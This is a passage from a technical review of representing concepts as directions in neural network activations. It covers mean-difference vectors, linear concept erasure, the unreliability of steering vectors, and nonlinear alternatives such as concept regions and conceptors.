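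Any such β satisfies β · m > 0. Otherwise, the average score would be no higher in the concept set than in the comparison set, and by Jensen's inequality a constant would do at least as well under any convex loss that is lower when concept examples score high and the others score low. Conversely, any β with β · m > 0 meets the assumption with a suitable rescaling and choice of α. The worst case is therefore taken over every direction less than 90 degrees from the mean difference.

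Adding a vector u of length 1 changes the model's score by β · u. If u points along m, the change is positive for every allowed β. For any other u, some allowed β makes the change negative. For example, if m = (1, 0) and u points along (1, −0.8), a β along (1, 2) makes it negative, since 1 × 1 − 0.8 × 2 = −0.6. Among vectors of a given length, the one along the mean difference therefore gives the best worst-case change in score.

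The guarantee covers the sign of the change but not its size, because β can be arbitrarily short or nearly perpendicular to m. If β were known, pushing along it would have the largest effect. Evidence about how the model uses the concept could rule out many of the allowed directions, and pushing in a different direction might then work better. The argument is therefore consistent with the experiments in which other directions steered better than the mean difference.

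The argument also treats everything after the edited layer as one linear score, although the later layers are nonlinear. For a small push on a single input, the gradient of the output can replace β. But the gradient varies between inputs and need not lie within 90 degrees of the mean difference. When Galeone and colleagues added a direction that perfectly detected questions about invented things, the model refused less often, so at least one of the argument's assumptions must fail for refusal in that model.

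### New examples and subgroups

Erasure is guaranteed only on the examples used to fit the edit. When He and colleagues tested LEACE on CelebA faces in four image models, they fitted each edit to roughly 90,000 images. A linear classifier had an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on those images and between 0.54 and 0.55 on new ones. Much more of the concept can remain when the edit is fitted to fewer examples. In *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain*, Razdan and Balamurugan (2026) fitted each edit to 120 examples, for seven traits such as sycophancy in three language models. On new examples, the average balanced accuracy of a newly trained linear classifier fell from 0.89 to 0.66 with LEACE and to 0.67 after removing 20 directions iteratively. *What does the Particle Transformer know about QCD?* (2026), a study of a physics model, sensibly accepts an erasure as complete only if a linear probe scores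 within 0.02 of chance on held-out data.

Two groups can also have equal means overall but unequal means within subgroups. He and colleagues give an example from chest X-rays, where the task is to detect a collapsed lung and the concept to erase is a chest tube. About 88% of the images with a tube show a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the others. Suppose a linear score for collapsed lung is one unit higher when the condition is present. To give both tube groups the same average, images with a tube must score 0.77 lower than images without one that have the same diagnosis. The edit therefore makes the score worse at detecting collapsed lungs, and among images with the same diagnosis, the score still carries information about the tube.

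LEACE lowered the AUROC of a linear probe for collapsed lung from 0.91 to 0.73. But among images with the same diagnosis, a linear classifier could still detect the tube with an AUROC of 0.61, and the better of a linear and a nonlinear classifier reached 0.77. He et al. then equalised the means within each diagnosis, which requires removing at most two directions. This raised the collapsed-lung AUROC back to 0.865 and left the better classifier's AUROC for the tube at 0.77. On CelebA, this method helped only when the concept and the task were strongly associated.

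*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) likewise found that, in a collection of professional biographies, most methods left information about the concept within task classes even when little was linearly readable overall. Ravfogel and colleagues had anticipated this problem in 2020, and in some experiments they trained each round's classifier on examples from only one profession.

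### What nonlinear layers can recover

A nonlinear classifier can still separate two sets whose means are equal. Suppose one coordinate is −2 or 2 equally often in the concept set, and −1 or 1 equally often in the comparison set. Both averages are zero, but the coordinate's absolute value separates the sets perfectly. On the new CelebA faces, a small neural network still detected the erased attributes with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.90.

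Using the true labels allows a smaller edit, but it can also add nonlinear information about the concept. EleutherAI warns of this for a version of LEACE that uses the labels. For example, if a coordinate takes only whole-number values, subtracting 0.3 from it only in the concept examples gives those examples, and no others, fractional values. In the X-ray experiment, a label-based correction of this kind made it easier for a neural network to detect the tube within each diagnosis, with an AUROC 0.07 to 0.14 higher than on unedited activations.

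A later layer can also make nonlinear information linearly readable again. In the example with values of −2, 2, −1 and 1, the outputs of two units that compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x) add up to the absolute value, which averages 2 in the concept set and 1 in the comparison set. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) reports a similar recovery. After LEACE removed the spatial extent of astronomical objects at the output of the first block, a linear probe in the next block explained 90.9% of the variation in a measure of extent, compared with 91.2% without the edit. The test does not show whether the network recomputed the old representation or formed a different one. The edit also did some lasting damage, since a probe at the end of the network explained 87% of the variation in redshift, down from 92%.

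The effect of erasure on behaviour also depends on the layer. In *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026), erasing negation at layer 6 of BERT reduced accuracy on a test of logical inference from 59% to 46%, but erasing it at deeper layers slightly improved accuracy on average. An unchanged output after linear erasure is therefore weak evidence that a network does not use the concept. For the same reason, the Particle Transformer study treats the accuracy that remains after erasing known physical quantities as an upper limit on the accuracy that comes from other information.

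## When does no single direction represent the concept?

Every estimator described so far returns one vector, whether or not one vector can represent the concept. The mean difference can be zero even when the two sets are easy to tell apart. If the examples form several groups, it can also point between the groups rather than at any of them. Even a direction that detects a concept well can have the opposite of the intended effect on many inputs when used for steering.

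### Averages that vanish or mislead

A nonlinear classifier can separate two sets with equal means, as it did after linear erasure. For example, if the concept is "badly exposed", underexposed and overexposed photographs may average out to normal brightness, leaving a mean difference of zero.

No single direction represents the concept when the concept set and the comparison set have the same centre but different spread. Suppose both sets are Gaussian in two dimensions and centred on (0, 0), and the variance in every direction is 9 for the concept set and 1 for the comparison set. Every linear score then has an AUROC of 0.5, while the squared distance from the centre has an AUROC of 9 / (9 + 1) = 0.9. With the same variances in ten dimensions, the squared distance reaches 0.999. With 60 examples per set in two dimensions, sampling error alone would give the estimated mean difference a length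 of about 0.6, and scaling it to length 1 would hide how short it was.

A concept can also consist of several clusters. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, give the example of a network that tells tigers, zebras, lions and cows apart. Its last layer has to make the four species linearly separable, but its training doesn't require a hyperplane to separate the striped animals from the unstriped ones. For example, tigers could be at (1, 1), zebras at (−1, −1), lions at (1, −1) and cows at (−1, 1). A line can separate any one species from the other three, but no line separates tigers and zebras from lions and cows, so a linear classifier for stripes gets at least one species wrong. The striped and unstriped animals both average (0, 0), so the mean difference is again zero. The product of the two coordinates does identify stripes, since it is positive for the striped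 species and negative for the others.

The mean difference can detect a concept perfectly and still misrepresent it. Suppose activations for unstriped photographs lie near (0, 0), those for tigers near (6, 0) and those for zebras near (0, 6). With equal numbers of tigers and zebras, the mean difference is (3, 3), which is 45 degrees from the direction of each animal's cluster. Every striped photograph scores higher along it than every unstriped one. But adding it to an unstriped photograph's activation gives a point near (3, 3), where no striped photograph lies, and later layers may not respond to that point as they do to stripes. The direction also depends on the mix of animals. It changes by 53 degrees, from (4.5, 1.5) to (1.5, 4.5), when the mix changes from three tigers per zebra to three zebras per tiger.

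### Steering vectors that push the wrong way

In the master's thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Joschka Braun studied why steering works for some behaviours and fails for others. Braun used 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about a model's behaviour and personality, such as whether it prefers a small reward now to a larger one later. For each behaviour, Braun ran Llama-2-7B-Chat on 250 questions, once with the answer that shows the behaviour and once with the other answer. The steering vector was the mean difference between the two activations at layer 13. Braun then added this vector while the model answered 500 other questions, and measured the change in the gap between the two answers' logits, the raw scores the model converts into probabilities.

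The vectors worked on average, but for about a third of the questions they made the desired answer less likely. This share ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviours.

Two measures of the training activations predicted the failures. Directional agreement is the average cosine similarity between the steering vector and each pair's activation difference. The discriminability index, d′, is the gap between the two sets' average scores along the steering vector, measured in standard deviations. Behaviours with higher values on either measure had larger steering effects and fewer questions where steering had the opposite of the intended effect.

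The paired differences tended to be longer for the more steerable behaviours, but their spread relative to their average length was similar for all behaviours, so inconsistent lengths do not explain the failures. A clearer contrast was how much the differences cancelled when Braun averaged them. Let δᵢ be the difference for pair i, m the average of these differences, and θᵢ the angle between δᵢ and m. The average of δᵢ · m is m · m, so

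average of ‖δᵢ‖ cos θᵢ = ‖m‖.

If the differences have similar lengths, their average cosine with their mean, m, is about the length of m divided by the length of a typical difference. Even for the most steerable behaviours, a typical difference was about twice as long as m, which implies an average cosine of about 0.5, or an angle of about 60 degrees between a typical difference and m. For the least steerable behaviours, a typical difference was more than four times as long as m, which implies an average cosine below 0.25.

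Braun also tried to improve the vectors by changing the training prompts, such as by adding instructions or worked examples. The seven kinds of prompt gave quite different vectors for the same behaviour, with cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, but none was clearly better. Depending on the kind of prompt, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on 29% to 43% of the questions. Behaviours that were hard to steer with one kind of prompt were usually hard to steer with the others.

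Braun concludes that the hard behaviours lack a good linear representation, so better training data cannot make steering reliable. That may be right, but Braun never steered with a different estimator. The thesis uses Fisher discriminant and logistic regression directions only to measure separation, and even the least steerable behaviours separated almost completely along both. This is weak evidence that a better direction exists, because Braun measured the separation on the same 1,000 activations used to compute the directions, in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues likewise found that logistic regression perfectly separated the training examples for all 148 of their image concepts. Some of the failures may also have a simpler cause, since earlier work by Tan and coauthors, which Braun cites, traced part of the unreliability to models' bias towards particular answer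 tokens, such as "A" over "B".

### One vector for four tasks

Adding more of a direction does not always give more of the same concept, and adding two directions does not always give both concepts, although people who steer models often assume so. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) used gradient descent to train vectors that violate both assumptions. One vector steered a language model for four different tasks, including writing with negative sentiment, when added at four different strengths. In another experiment, two vectors each steered for a different task, but their sum steered for an unrelated third task.

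A few nonlinear units are enough to produce such effects. If s is the strength of a push, the expression

max(0, s − 1) − 2 max(0, s − 2) + max(0, s − 3)

equals 1 at s = 2 and 0 at s = 1, s = 3 and every higher strength. A later layer that computes it could trigger a behaviour near one strength only. Similarly, max(0, s₁ + s₂ − 1) is 0 when either of two vectors is present alone at strength 1, but 1 when both are.

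Hewitt's results mean that a steering vector that works at one strength, or on its own, may fail at another strength or in combination with other vectors. The results have less bearing on reading a concept from activations. A probe scores activations that the network produces from ordinary inputs, whereas steering may move an activation to where no ordinary input would put it. A concept can vary linearly among ordinary activations even if later layers respond nonlinearly to artificial ones. Hewitt accepts that linear probes work well and that some directions may be truly linear. But an accurate probe does not show that the network itself uses the probe's score to measure how much of the concept is present.

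Hewitt's experiments show that these vectors exist, but not that a mean difference from ordinary examples is likely to be one of them. Hewitt optimised the vectors, and one could object that a mean difference is a more natural object. Hewitt replies, fairly, that averages in high-dimensional spaces are odd objects too, and challenges anyone who relies on the distinction to define it.

### When linear classifiers are enough for detection

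An analyst can test whether a single direction is enough to detect a concept by comparing a linear classifier with a nonlinear one on new examples. On photographs of faces and skin, Zaigrajew and colleagues found no significant difference between the linear classifiers and two nonlinear ones, a support vector machine with a curved boundary and TabPFN, a pretrained network for tabular data. A single direction evidently captured nearly everything that these classifiers could detect. The linear support vector machine detected facial attributes better than the mean difference did, so the best direction was not always the mean difference.

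Whether a nonlinear probe is more accurate than a linear one depends on the network and the training data. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) compares linear probes with nonlinear ones, which are small neural networks, on FSprites, a dataset of images with many combinations of attributes. When the training examples covered 93% of the combinations, the nonlinear probes raised accuracy from 0.80 to 0.92 in a ResNet-50 trained with the DINO method, but only from 0.79 to 0.82 in one trained on ImageNet. When they covered 25%, the linear probe was more accurate in the ImageNet network (0.59 versus 0.55). A nonlinear classifier needs enough varied examples to benefit from its flexibility, so a tie on a small sample does not prove that the concept is linear.

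### Concept regions

Crabbé and van der Schaar replace the direction with a region of activation space. They start from a kernel κ(a, a′), a function that measures how close two activations are, and score an activation by

ρ(a) = average of κ(a, aᵢ) over the concept set − average of κ(a, aⱼ) over the comparison set.

The concept region is where this score is positive. If κ were the dot product a · a′, the score would be a · μ_c − a · μ_r = a · m, which is the score along the mean difference. If κ instead decreases with distance, the concept region can have several separate parts. With κ = exp(−½ ‖a − a′‖²) and the four animals at the corners of the square, the score is 0.37 at the tigers and zebras and −0.37 at the lions and cows.

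The formula needs no training, but scoring one activation means comparing it with every example. To reduce the number of comparisons, Crabbé and van der Schaar fit a support vector machine with the same kind of kernel, whose score depends only on the support vectors. They tested it on networks that classify handwritten digits, heartbeats and bird species, with 200 examples in each set. The support vector machine was substantially more accurate on new examples than a linear classifier, especially in the deeper layers, which have fewer dimensions and so give a hyperplane fewer ways to separate the examples.

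The region score, which replaces the TCAV score, is the share of a class's examples that fall inside the concept region. Its correlation with the true share of examples that show the concept was 1.00 for digits, 0.99 for heartbeats and 0.86 for birds, compared with 0.60, 0.74 and 0.52 for TCAV. This comparison favours the region score because TCAV measures whether a concept raises the network's score for a class, which need not match how often the concept appears in that class. A region gives no single vector to add or erase, although the gradient of ρ gives a direction that varies from point to point.

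### A distribution over vectors

In *Beyond Single Concept Vector* (2024; International Conference on Learning Representations, 2025), Zhao, Zhao and colleagues represent a concept by a Gaussian distribution over directions. For each of 16 concepts, such as "bird", they had GPT-4o write 5,000 texts about the concept and 5,000 others. They then trained 1,000 logistic regression classifiers, each on 1,000 randomly drawn texts of each kind. The average of the classifiers' weight vectors is the centre of the Gaussian, and the variance of each coordinate gives its spread; they ignore correlations between coordinates.

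The trained vectors had pairwise cosines of roughly 0.8 to 0.9, while vectors sampled within one standard deviation of the centre had pairwise cosines above 0.93. Much of this increase comes from the sampling rule. Restricting every coordinate to within one standard deviation of the centre cuts its variance to 29% of the original, which would raise cosines from 0.8–0.9 to 0.93–0.97.

The distribution shows how much the classifier varies with its training sample, not how many dimensions the concept has. A concept with one exact direction would still produce some spread. For the tigers near (6, 0) and the zebras near (0, 6), large random samples would all give nearly the same vector, so the Gaussian would be narrow even though the concept has two clusters.

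The steering test also used one direction at a time. Zhao and colleagues averaged the sampled vectors and used the average to turn Llama-2-7B-Chat's angry film reviews into joyful ones. The table shows each method at the steering strength that gave the highest joyfulness rating from GPT-4o.

| Vector | Joyfulness (higher is better) | Repetition and disorder (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 1.80 | 5.44 |
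| One classifier trained on all the texts | 3.02 | 5.92 |
| Average of sampled vectors, within one standard deviation | 2.98 | 4.86 |

The averaged vector steered about as well as the single classifier and produced more fluent text. This supports averaging over many classifiers but does not show that the concept needs more than one direction.

### Subspaces and curved paths

Other methods use several directions. A conceptor, for example, finds the principal directions of a set of activations and multiplies the component along each one by e / (e + c), where e is the average squared activation along that direction and c is a constant. This leaves components along strong directions almost unchanged and shrinks the rest towards zero. *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (2026) reports that the resulting subspace contains more than 95% of the mean difference. Conceptors steered at least as well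 as added vectors at layers where the concept had several dimensions, and they produced fewer degenerate outputs. Since the subspace contains most of the mean difference, any advantage has to come from its other directions or from scaling the activations instead of adding a vector to them.

*MAxBench* (2026), a benchmark for concepts with several dimensions, describes a method for handling separate clusters. The method models activation space as a set of local Gaussian regions. A user can move an activation towards the centre of one region, or adjust it along that region's own directions. In the striped example, a user could push an activation towards tigers or towards zebras instead of into the empty space between them. The benchmark also scores the diversity of the steered outputs, because a method may produce the concept reliably but only in one form.

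Steering in a straight line can also fail when a concept lies on a curve. If the seven days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, the midpoint between Monday and Thursday is only 0.22 from the centre, far from all seven days. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compares straight paths with paths along a surface fitted to the activations. In one experiment, language models read sequences of arbitrary words generated by a random walk on a graph. Steering in a straight line between two words' positions made the output jump from one word to the other, while steering along the surface gave separate control over the graph's dimensions.

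### Checking whether one direction suffices

The simplest check is to estimate the direction separately from two random halves of the data and compare the results. If the two contrasted sets of examples have equal means, the halves give unrelated directions. Braun compared steering vectors estimated from small subsets with one estimated from 500 pairs. For most behaviours, the cosine similarity between the two vectors passed 0.9 at 100 pairs, and it rose fastest for the behaviours that were easiest to steer.

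Agreement between random halves of the concept set doesn't show that a single direction represents the concept, because both halves contain the same mixture of clusters. Splitting the set by a known property is more informative. Random halves of the tigers and zebras both give a vector close to (3, 3), while splitting by species gives (6, 0) and (0, 6), which are at right angles.

The prompts can also make vectors agree for reasons that have little to do with the behaviour. When Braun's training prompts contained instructions but no answer, the vector from only ten pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the vector from the full set, yet steering was no more reliable. The instructions probably shifted the activations in much the same way for every question.

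Plotting the scores of both sets along the direction shows how the sets overlap. Sets with equal means but unequal spread appear as a wide and a narrow distribution with the same centre. The plot can still miss clusters. For example, tigers and zebras have identical scores along (3, 3). To find such clusters, an analyst can remove that direction from the concept activations and plot the scores along the first principal component of what remains. In this example, that component is (1, −1), and the two species form peaks along it at about 4.2 and −4.2. The plots should use examples that were not used to estimate the direction.

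For steering, the analyst can add the vector at several strengths and plot each input's response. Braun used seven strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5 times the vector, and fitted a line to the average response. The average can hide inputs that move the wrong way. If 65% of inputs move by 2 units in the intended direction and 35% move by 1 unit in the other, the average is still a gain of 0.95. If one direction suffices, the individual curves should rise together over the planned range of strengths. A vector like Hewitt's could pass this test for one task within a narrow range, so measuring other behaviours at each strength is also useful. Random vectors of the same length provide a baseline, since adding any large enough vector will change the output.
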